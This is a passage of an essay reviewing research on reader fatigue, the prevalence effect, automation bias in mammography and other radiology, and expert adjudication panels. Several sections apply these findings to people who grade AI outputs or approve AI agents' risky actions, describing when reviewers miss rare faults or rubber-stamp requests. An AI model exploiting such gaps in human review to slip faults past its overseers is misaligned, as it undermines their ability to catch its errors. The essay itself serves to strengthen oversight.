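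Tired readers can flag more cases rather than fewer. RSNA's *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs* (2022) covers screening with tomosynthesis, which produces hundreds of images of each breast examination instead of four. For radiologists with five years' experience or less, the odds of recalling a woman rose by 11.5% with every hour of the day. More experienced radiologists showed no such rise. Within a batch of mammograms, by contrast, recalls become less frequent as the reader works through it.

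### Detection over the course of one task

During the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes and aircraft after about 45. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance also dropped after half an hour. Such findings are the basis for rules that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) counts only four earlier studies of this decline in vigilance in real working conditions, compared with 608 indexed studies in all.

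Radar and mammograms differ in how long a signal stays visible, which may matter. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that classic vigilance experiments use signals that soon vanish, whereas a medical image stays until the reader moves on.

Laboratory results from radiology are mixed. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six studies. During a series of 100 chest CT scans, sensitivity fell by 41 percentage points with hardly any gain in specificity, but the experimenters had fixed the scrolling speed. During a series of 60 bone X-rays, sensitivity held steady and specificity rose by 27 points. In sessions of 27 mammograms, both improved. A more recent experiment, *Measuring reader fatigue in the interpretation of screening digital breast tomosynthesis (DBT)*, found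 that the blinks of 23 readers grew longer over 40 cases, a sign of fatigue, but their accuracy did not change detectably.

CO-OPS, the English trial of reading order, tested in ordinary screening whether two readers would find more cancers if they read each batch in opposite orders. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order by both readers, or forwards by one and backwards by the other. Both readers worked backwards through half the same-order batches, so that a reader working in reverse could not tell which arrangement applied. If attention declined towards the end of a batch, readers working in opposite orders would be most attentive when reading different women's images. They would then disagree more often, and arbitration of some of those disagreements would lead to extra cancers being found.

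Reversing the order had no such effect. The two readers disagreed about 3.43% of women when they read in opposite orders and 3.48% when they read in the same order. The confidence interval for the difference in cancer detection ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which rules out the gain of 0.05 points that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had hoped for. The result was the same at the centres where the second reader could not see the first reader's decision.

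An exploratory analysis then examined how individual readers' results changed over the course of a batch. The average recall rate fell from 6.4% for the first case to 4.6% for the fortieth. The odds of finding a cancer hardly changed. The odds ratio for the fortieth case compared with the first was 0.987 (uncertainty range 0.929 to 1.048), where 1 means no change.

Readers seem to have dropped false alarms at no cost. But a higher threshold alone would have produced a fall in sensitivity too small for the trial to detect. Suppose that 9 in 1,000 women have cancer and that a reader catches 85% of them at the start of the batch. Holding d' constant gives the sensitivity at the end:

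| | First case | Fortieth case |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Sensitivity | 85% (assumed) | 80% (predicted) |
| False-alarm rate | 5.7% | 3.9% |
| z(hit rate) | 1.04 | 0.86 |
| z(false-alarm rate) | −1.58 | −1.76 |
| d' | 2.62 | 2.62 |

A fall in sensitivity from 85% to 80% corresponds to an odds ratio for finding a cancer of about 0.95, well inside the margin. The fall in recall is smaller in the trial's statistical model than in the raw averages, with an odds ratio of 0.83, and would leave sensitivity at about 83%. Either way, more than a million women were too few to show whether false alarms fell without more cancers being missed, or whether more missed cancers accompanied the fall, as they ordinarily would.

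The 2024 analysis extended this to readers who read up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break. It also counted cancers that appeared within three years of screening. Recall fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% at the two-hundredth case, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found no significant fall in cancers detected. They conclude that accuracy improves with time on task, and that screening programmes should let experts work long sessions if they wish.

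The first conclusion is too strong. The odds ratio for detecting a cancer was 0.998 for every five further cases, with a margin of error from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 cases, this compounds to about 0.92, with a margin from roughly 0.79 to 1.03. The odds of detecting a cancer at the end of such a session may have been the same as at the start, or a fifth lower. The researchers think a change in threshold is the likely explanation.

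In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings of Norwegian screening mammograms by 148 radiologists. Between the 10th and 150th case in a batch, estimated sensitivity fell from 88.6% to 85.9%, while specificity rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. The ability to tell cancers from normal cases, measured by d', barely changed (2.83 to 2.82), so almost all of the change looks like a higher threshold for calling a case positive. Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only when the other reader had caught the cancer. True sensitivity was therefore lower at both points, and including cancers that both readers missed could alter the comparison.

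### Why rare targets are easier to miss

The threshold for reporting an abnormality may rise during a batch because the reader sees one normal case after another. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when they appeared in 50% of displays, 16% when they appeared in 10%, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Wolfe's explanation is that people who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they report a target and give up searching sooner.

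Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this on radiologists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital practice, slowly enough that only about 1% of all cases contained cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half the cases contained cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic. False alarms were less common in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27%, though chance could explain that difference.

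The figures imply a d' of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. At the laboratory d', raising the threshold enough to cut false alarms from 27% to 20% would have raised misses only from 12% to about 17%. The rest of the rise in misses might be due to shorter searches or to chance, because the 20% is only ten of 50 normal mammograms. If the true false-alarm rate was nearer 11%, which is consistent with the data, a higher threshold would explain nearly all the extra misses.

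The setting differed as well as the prevalence, since radiologists in the laboratory knew that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. Changing only the prevalence in the clinic is hardly possible, because doctors would notice at once if half their patients had cancer. Other evidence is less clear. Evans and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which prevalence did not affect the AUC, although a later reanalysis found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted.

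A higher threshold for rare problems is partly rational. Flagging a case is worthwhile when the prior odds that it is faulty, multiplied by the strength of the evidence and by how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, exceed 1. If half of all cases are faulty and both mistakes are equally bad, any evidence that favours a fault is enough. If one case in 100 is faulty, the evidence must be more than 99 times as common in faulty cases as in sound ones. An evaluator should keep the old threshold only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may be true of an early cancer or a serious security hole, but nobody can expect an evaluator to make that adjustment by instinct.

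### Fatigue among people who judge AI outputs

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in people who grade AI outputs, and even less that measures accuracy against known answers. To monitor fatigue, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) recorded how long each participant spent on each of 60 pairs of AI-written stories. The fastest participant took a median of 108 seconds per pair and the slowest 418. The researchers kept the data of one unusually fast participant, partly because the pace stayed steady. A steady pace does not show that the participant's judgement stayed consistent, and story quality has no answer key against which to check it.

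Practice can outweigh tiredness over a longer project. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021), people checked whether sources supported AI-written text, and a project lead audited samples of their work from successive rounds. The quality of their work stayed high for conversations and rose for summaries. However, the samples varied in size, and quality tended to be lower in the larger ones.

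In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 human-written tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, and their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which the researchers interpret as working on autopilot.

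The later fall in agreement need not mean that the students had become careless, because some of the early agreement may have come from conversation. Kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute the longer gaps in the later work to exams and deadlines. But students who label the same tweet within a minute may well be sitting together, and although the software hid their answers from each other, it could not stop them talking.

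People who use AI at work describe checking less when they are short of time. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output, and some noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking properly. These accounts can't be used to measure how many errors went unnoticed.

### Session length, batches and AI that is seldom wrong

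Evidence from mammography, where readers set their own pace, gives little support for compulsory breaks every 20 minutes. People checking a finished answer or a proof also set their own pace. Watching an AI agent act in real time is more like monitoring radar, because a harmful step can pass while the evaluator is looking elsewhere. Short watches may make more sense there, though nobody appears to have tested this. The evidence for limiting the length of whole shifts is stronger. An organisation that needs cover at night could at least keep its hardest cases for the daytime, as Zhou and colleagues suggest for advanced scans.

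A break also changes a reader's threshold for recall. Readers in England had a recall rate of about 5% when they started again after at least eight hours away from reading, and 4.7% when breaks as short as 20 minutes were also included. An organisation that worries more about missed faults than false alarms might therefore want more breaks even if its evaluators are not tired, while one with too many false alarms might prefer longer batches.

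If evaluators grade all of one model's outputs and then all of another's, the second model may receive fewer flags simply because the evaluators' thresholds for flagging have risen. In CO-OPS, the average recall rate fell by more than a quarter within 40 cases. Mixing the outputs in random order prevents this shift from favouring either model, but evaluators may still overlook faults late in the session.

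To detect tired evaluators automatically, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends watching for review times that shrink while approval rates stay the same. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and planting known errors in their work. Review time alone seems a poor warning sign. Screening readers sped up by a quarter without a detectable loss of sensitivity, and Hanna and colleagues found that radiologists slowed down after a night shift, when they performed worst.

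The prevalence effect becomes more relevant as AI systems improve, because their faults become rarer. Suppose evaluators of AI outputs missed faults at the rates Evans and colleagues found for cancers. If half of 10,000 outputs were faulty, the evaluators would miss 12% of the faults and let 600 through. If 1% were faulty, they would miss 30% and let 30 through. Users would still be much better off in the second case. But a developer who had tested the evaluators on a set in which half the outputs were faulty would believe they catch 88% of faults, when they would catch only 70% at the lower fault rate.

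One response is to show evaluators fewer sound outputs. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest that if AI removed the plainly normal scans, disease would be more common among the rest and readers might catch a larger share of it, though reading only difficult scans all day could tire them faster. Marks that an AI places on the image, however, can reduce how much of it a reader searches.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a related argument about AI agents that must ask a person to approve risky actions. In its model, every request uses some of the reviewer's attention and makes automatic approval more likely. Beyond a certain point, asking about more actions lets more dangerous ones through, so the safest policy leaves some low-risk actions unreviewed. This conclusion depends on how quickly reviewers tire, which the researchers assumed rather than measured in people. The mammography results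 are a reason to measure that rate first, because readers in those studies read as many as 200 cases in a row without the collapse in detection that decades of laboratory work had predicted.

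## Automation bias: how AI advice changes expert judgement

An AI system that marks suspicious spots on scans could help counter reader fatigue and the prevalence effect, because it doesn't tire during a night shift and a long run of normal scans doesn't raise its threshold. But the marks also change how a reader judges the image. She may accept a wrong mark, or search less carefully where there is none.

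*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) traces research on automation bias back to aviation. Radiologists encountered the problem before current AI, when they used computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms for a radiologist to check. According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), several studies showed that introducing this software could make radiologists perform worse. As software becomes more accurate, readers have more reason to stop checking its output.

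### Bias, justified trust and neglect

An error of commission is accepting wrong advice, as when an AI marks a harmless calcium deposit and the reader calls the woman back for more tests because of it. An error of omission is missing something because the AI did not flag it. Someone reviewing code with an AI assistant can make either error, by approving a needless change the assistant recommended or by overlooking a security hole because the assistant listed no problems.

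A reader can follow wrong advice without being biased. Suppose she is right in 85% of cases, an AI is right in 95%, and she cannot tell which cases the AI gets wrong. Her best policy is to follow it every time, even though she will sometimes give up a correct answer. She shows automation bias only if she gives the advice more weight than it deserves, given what she can see for herself. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) define the term this way in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They call the opposite fault, giving the advice too little weight, automation neglect. In their joint statement *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies warn of a similar fault, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information that comes from an algorithm.

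Anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first opinion one encounters, is broader than automation bias because the opinion can come from a person or a machine. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Some of the harm that researchers find with AI advice might therefore also occur when a second reader sees a colleague's decision, as most second readers in English breast screening can.

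Researchers can measure the effect of advice only if the same kind of readers judge cases with known answers both with and without advice. The best-known mammogram experiment has no readings without advice.

### Accepting wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system but the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

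The last column of the table combines the two reported rates, on the basis that 28 suggestions were right and 12 wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

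Accepting every suggestion without looking at the images would have given the right answer 70% of the time, and the inexperienced radiologists did worse. They adopted about 80% of the right suggestions, and when the suggestion was wrong they gave a wrong answer 80% of the time. If most of those wrong answers matched the suggested category, they followed right and wrong suggestions about equally often, so their own reading of the images did little to help them tell the two apart. The very experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but when the suggestion was wrong they still gave a wrong answer more than half the time.

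Nobody read the mammograms without advice, so the gap between 82.3% and 45.5% can't be split into the benefit of right advice and the harm of wrong advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 65% alone, right advice raised their score by about 17 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 20. Their 45.5% is based on only 60 readings by five radiologists. An answer one category off counted as wrong, even where it would not have changed the woman's care.

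AI systems in clinical use are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, so the total harm in practice should be smaller. But frequent mistakes may have made the radiologists more cautious. If so, people using a more accurate system would be more likely to follow each mistake it made.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, compared the same readers with and without AI. Nine radiologists examined 20 MRI scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In half the scans, a commercial AI had marked a harmless structure as an aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart.

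The false marks mainly influenced the three least experienced radiologists. They rated the marked spots as certainly free of an aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings without AI, but in only 7 with it. They recommended a follow-up MRI in 9 cases without AI and in 21 with it. The three moderately experienced radiologists gave 18 "certainly free" ratings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that chance could explain. The three most experienced gave 19 both times.

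Some of this extra suspicion was justified. According to figures cited by Kim and colleagues, such software flags 91.2% of patients with an aneurysm and 16.5% of those without. A flag should therefore multiply the odds of an aneurysm by about 5.5, so a radiologist who had put the chance at 1% should raise it to about 5%. Moving from "certainly not" to "probably not" can thus be the right response even if the flag later proves false. The follow-up scans are still a burden, because if 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one flag in ten will be correct.

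The inexperienced radiologists also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the aneurysms without it and all of them with it. But Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the AI misses an aneurysm. Many of the radiologists assumed that the makers had tuned the software to miss very little, and they worried little about such misses.

Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding they did not believe, for fear of legal trouble. The patient would get the same unnecessary scan as if the radiologist had trusted the AI, but better judgement would not prevent it.

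Experience may protect readers more when the AI's advice is easy to check. In Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Junior trainees chose the right next step in 45.3% of cases when the estimate was wrong, compared with 77.3% when it was right. Senior trainees' accuracy hardly changed (89.3% with wrong estimates and 90.7% with right ones). The wrong estimates differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the text described what the images showed, so a trained reader could notice the contradiction. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had to interpret the images themselves, and even the most experienced often made mistakes.

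### Missing what the AI leaves unmarked

When the AI overlooks a cancer, the reader has no mark to examine and doubt, as they would with a false alarm. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested these errors of omission with a commercial AI and ten readers from the English screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, again with the AI, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale from 0 to 100. An eye tracker recorded where the readers looked.

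The researchers deliberately chose many cases where the AI was wrong. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and put false marks on 14 normal ones.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on 14 cancers the AI missed (median reader) | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity on 14 normal cases with false marks (median reader) | 21% | 39% |

With the AI, the median reader found five or six of the 14 cancers it had missed, compared with ten without it. We would expect this drop from automation bias. But the readers also cleared more of the normal cases that the AI had marked, which they would not have done if they had simply followed its marks.

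The scores may explain this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged this case without the AI, and only two did with it. These marks count as false alarms in the study, but a reader who was already suspicious may have found a score of 35 reassuring. If so, readers followed the AI's advice both when they cleared normal women and when they missed cancers.

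The readers may also have become stricter in general during the second round, since their false alarms on the normal cases fell from 79% to 61%. Under the bell-curve model that separates skill from threshold, the same rise in threshold for the cancers would have lowered sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. Sensitivity actually fell to 39%, which suggests that the missing marks did additional harm. This is a rough estimate from the medians of ten readers. Every reader also did the unaided round first, so the study cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of reading the cases a second time.

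Readers' eye movements changed much less than their decisions. On the cancers the AI missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That average doesn't show whether they failed to look at the cancer or looked at it and decided it was harmless. The difference matters because making readers search the whole image would help only if they hadn't looked.

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, found clearer signs of a narrower search with AI, but better overall performance. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, both with and without AI. With AI, their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they spent 5.4 seconds looking at the area of the cancer instead of 4.4. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Their sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, just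 short of statistical significance.

These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues. When readers' attention shifts towards the AI's marks, they are more likely to find a cancer that is marked and to miss one that isn't. Whether they do better on balance depends on how often the AI marks the cancer.

### How many cancers the AI can afford to miss

Suppose that AI advice raises a reader's sensitivity by 5 percentage points on the cancers the AI flags and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses. If the AI misses a share m of all cancers, the overall change in sensitivity, in percentage points, is

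5 × (1 − m) − 32 × m = 5 − 37m

AI advice helps readers find more cancers overall as long as m, the share of cancers the AI misses, is below 5/37, or about 13.5%. Out of 1,000 cancers, an AI that misses 100 would help readers find 45 more of the other 900 but lead them to overlook 32 of the 100, a net gain of 13. An AI that misses 200 would help them find 40 more and lead them to overlook 64, a net loss of 24.

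Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, cite a study in which AI missed 14% of cancers. With these assumptions, such a system would leave sensitivity almost unchanged, even though it finds 86% of cancers by itself. But the result depends heavily on the two assumed effects:

| Gain on cancers the AI flags | Loss on cancers it misses | AI helps while it misses fewer than |
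|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 32 points | 5.9% |
| 5 points | 32 points | 13.5% |
| 5 points | 16 points | 23.8% |
| 10 points | 32 points | 23.8% |

The loss of 32 points comes from Taib and colleagues' small set of cases, which were chosen to be difficult, so it may be too high for ordinary screening. The gain of 5 points is close to the 5.5 that Gommers and colleagues found, but their figure covers all cancers, including any the AI missed. If their AI missed a tenth of the cancers and readers lost 32 points on those, the gain on the rest must have been nearly 10 points. The break-even point would then be about 23%.

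The calculation also leaves out false alarms and assumes a single reader whose misses nobody catches. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which tested actual screening, sensitivity was higher with AI support than with standard double reading, so the loss does not necessarily outweigh the gain.

A developer can use the same formula to find out whether AI assistance helps evaluators. It requires three measurements: how often the assistant overlooks a fault, how much it helps evaluators with the faults it points out, and how much worse evaluators do on the faults it overlooks. Testing the assistant alone provides only the first of these.

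### Giving good advice too little weight

Agarwal and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and found mainly the opposite of automation bias. They had 227 radiologists judge chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, and measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five specialists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own closer to them, but on average they became no more accurate.

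Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, and got worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. A radiologist who correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement would not get worse on average, because they could always ignore the prediction.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers fitted a model of how people combine evidence:

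log(odds after seeing the AI) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's output is if the disease is present than if it is absent, given what the radiologist already knows. A person who combines the evidence correctly has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation bias means b is greater than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller than d. The best-fitting version gave b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

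Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI's output is eight times as likely if the patient has the disease as if the patient doesn't. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, she would put the chance at only about 34%.

Neglect of this kind wastes some of the AI's benefit, but it can't explain why radiologists got worse, because giving useful advice too little weight is still better than ignoring it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake, which is that radiologists treat the AI as an independent source even though its opinion overlaps with theirs because both are looking at the same X-ray.

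For example, a radiologist might see a shadow that she expects the AI to score at 60%, but the AI scores it at 30%. She should become less suspicious, because the score is lower than she expected. But if only 10% of patients have the disease, 30% seems high when taken by itself, and she becomes more suspicious instead. According to the researchers' model, treating the AI's score as independent of their own reading would push radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5% of their assessments, and their accuracy did fall in those cases.

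This does not contradict the results of Dratsch and colleagues. Readers who give advice too little weight will still be right more often after good advice than after bad. To tell whether readers trusted the advice too much or too little, researchers also need unaided readings and a measure of how reliable the advice is. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better with AI, and the estimated weights varied from person to person.

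Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers rejected both good and bad advice in a simulated double reading of mammograms from 220 women. The first reader was either an AI or one of five radiologists. Four other radiologists then read each case with the first reader's marks in view, and in half the cases they knew whether the marks came from an AI. With each breast counted separately, the second readers removed 193 of the 394 false alarms and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. They also dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all from the AI.

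Seven of the dismissals happened when the second reader knew that the marks came from an AI and six when she did not, so distrust of machines does not seem to explain them. The cancers were mostly small or subtle, and Sossavi and colleagues suggest that badly fitting boxes around the tumours and too many false marks may have contributed. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, consensus panels likewise gave less weight to AI flags than to radiologists' flags.

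After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reading came from the AI. Sossavi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that second readers scrutinised AI opinions more closely. However, many of the AI's false alarms may have been easier to reject. Second readers corrected 63% of its false marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses.

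Hospital records show that radiologists change how they treat AI advice over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. In the first year, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the radiologists may have learned when the AI is right, or may have stopped questioning it.

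Rejecting 12% of flags can be appropriate only if roughly 12% are false. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for such software. If 15% of patients had a clot, software this accurate would flag 132 patients with a clot and 119 without one in every 1,000, so nearly half of its flags would be false. Radiologists who rejected only 12% of them would be accepting most of the false alarms. The hospital's system may be much more accurate than that, but the rejection rate can't show whether it is. Some radiologists, though, rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none. If they saw similar patients, they can't all have been giving the AI's advice the right weight.

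### Remedies

An organisation could require readers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Readers would then have to search the whole image without relying on the AI's marks, and the organisation could measure how the advice changes their answers. But this would lose much of the time that AI saves. The radiologists in the aneurysm study looked at the AI's findings first and took an average of 136 seconds per scan, compared with 179 without AI.

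There is little evidence on how well this remedy works. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists diagnosed 50 patients without AI and then the same patients with it. The estimates of neglect and double counting come from these radiologists and 33 others who also judged each case with and without AI. So judging a case first does not seem to guarantee that radiologists combine the advice correctly with their own view, though the researchers did not set out to test it as a remedy. Judging first may prevent errors of omission in the search without correcting how much weight readers give the advice.

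Another remedy is to lower the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. Taib and colleagues favour this because their readers could dismiss false marks but did badly on cancers the AI hadn't marked. In the break-even example, reducing the AI's misses from 14% to 8% would turn a loss of about 2 cancers per 1,000 into a gain of about 20.

A lower threshold also produces more false marks, and the gain may shrink as readers learn to ignore them. According to AuntMinnie, the median reading time was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. Sossavi and colleagues' second readers accepted about half of all false alarms. The researchers estimated that in ordinary screening, readers would recall 20.8% of women after a first reading by their AI, which had low specificity, and 16.8% after a first reading by a radiologist. In the aneurysm study, false marks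 influenced inexperienced readers most. A low threshold therefore suits experienced readers better, provided that the false marks remain few enough to check properly.

Dratsch, quoted by RSNA, suggested showing readers how confident the AI is. But the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw the AI's probabilities and still got worse on cases where it was uncertain. Showing only a number seems to leave readers with the difficult task of working out how much it should change their minds.

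A system that tells readers when to disregard the AI might do better. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes one that sorts mammograms into three groups: those where a positive AI result is reliable, those where a negative result is reliable, and uncertain cases where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Average sensitivity was 95% with this guidance, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, said that specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

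This is promising, but the test was very different from ordinary screening. About a third of the mammograms that unaided readers passed as normal showed cancer. Oddly, sensitivity rose substantially with no detectable loss of specificity, yet AUC did not detectably improve. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for tests in more varied populations.

Telling readers where an opinion comes from is easier. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1% of cases when they knew whether the first reader was an AI or a person, and in 13.6% when they did not. The study's summary reports these figures for AI first readers, but its results section reports them for first readers in general. The second readers had also received a summary of the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, so when they knew an opinion came from the AI, they knew what kinds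 of error to expect.

General training in AI may not be enough to prevent automation bias. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Physicians whose language-model advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice had no such errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the harm from the errors.

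A more radical response is to keep the AI's and the radiologist's judgements separate. In an editorial described in Applied Radiology's *Reimagining AI in Radiology* (2025), Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar propose distinct roles for AI and radiologists. In support of this, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of the X-ray cases they studied should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its estimate. Those radiologists couldn't be misled by the AI, but nobody would check the cases left to it for disease it missed.

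## Adjudication panels

When an AI and a radiologist read the same scan separately, they sometimes disagree, and someone has to decide which answer stands. Hospitals had this problem with pairs of human readers long before AI. How hospitals settle these disagreements determines which mistakes get corrected, but when both readers make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to settle.

### Votes, averages, arbiters and discussion

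In a majority vote, an odd number of experts judge each case separately and the more common answer wins. The experts don't have to meet and can't persuade each other. But a vote doesn't take their reasons into account, and a hesitant opinion counts as much as a confident one.

Averaging radiologists' probability estimates keeps some of the information about their confidence that a majority vote discards. Suppose three radiologists put the chance of cancer at 40%, 40% and 95%. If each votes for cancer only above 50%, the panel votes two to one against cancer. The average is about 58%, so the same threshold applied to the average would favor cancer. If the third radiologist is right, averaging catches a cancer that the vote would miss. But one overconfident radiologist can also swing an average more easily than a vote.

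In arbitration, as in English breast screening, a third reader or a small group decides the cases two readers disagree on, usually after seeing both opinions. In discussion until consensus, three or more experts judge the cases separately, then discuss any disagreements until everyone accepts the same answer. Real programmes mix these methods, for example by requiring a group of arbiters to reach a consensus.

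### The arithmetic of a majority

Suppose three experts are each right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

majority accuracy = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.85, this gives 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, or about 94%.

Arbitration can be as accurate with fewer readings. Two such experts are both right in 72.25% of cases and disagree in 25.5%. If a third expert then picks the right answer in 85% of the disputed cases, the panel is again right 93.9% of the time, but it needs the third reading in only about a quarter of cases. The result depends on how accurate the arbiter is on disputed cases, which are probably harder than average. An arbiter who gets 70% of them right brings the panel's accuracy to 90%, and one who gets 95% right brings it to 96.5%.

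Shared errors reduce the gain. In the table, each expert is still wrong in 15% of cases, but some of those are cases that every expert gets wrong. The remaining errors are independent.

| Cases that every expert gets wrong | One expert | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 85% | 92.1% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 85% | 89.2% | 89.9% |
| 15% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

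If the experts all misjudge the same 10% of cases, adding two more experts raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. Arbitration and discussion don't help either, because the experts don't disagree about these cases.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the panel's best member. If one expert is right 95% of the time and her two colleagues are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 89% of the time, because the colleagues outvote her whenever they agree against her.

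### What discussion found in photographs of the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. Doctors screen for it with photographs of the back of the eye and grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared several ways of arriving at a grade.

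Three retina specialists first graded 1,958 photographs separately. They then met and discussed every photograph they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, which the researchers used as the reference standard. Three general ophthalmologists also graded the photographs, without discussing them. The table shows how well each group detected moderate or worse disease in the 1,813 photographs that were clear enough to grade.

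| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Retina specialists, individually | 74.4% to 82.1% | 99.1% to 99.3% |
| Majority of the specialists, before discussion | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Ophthalmologists, individually | 74.9% to 76.4% | 97.5% to 99.1% |
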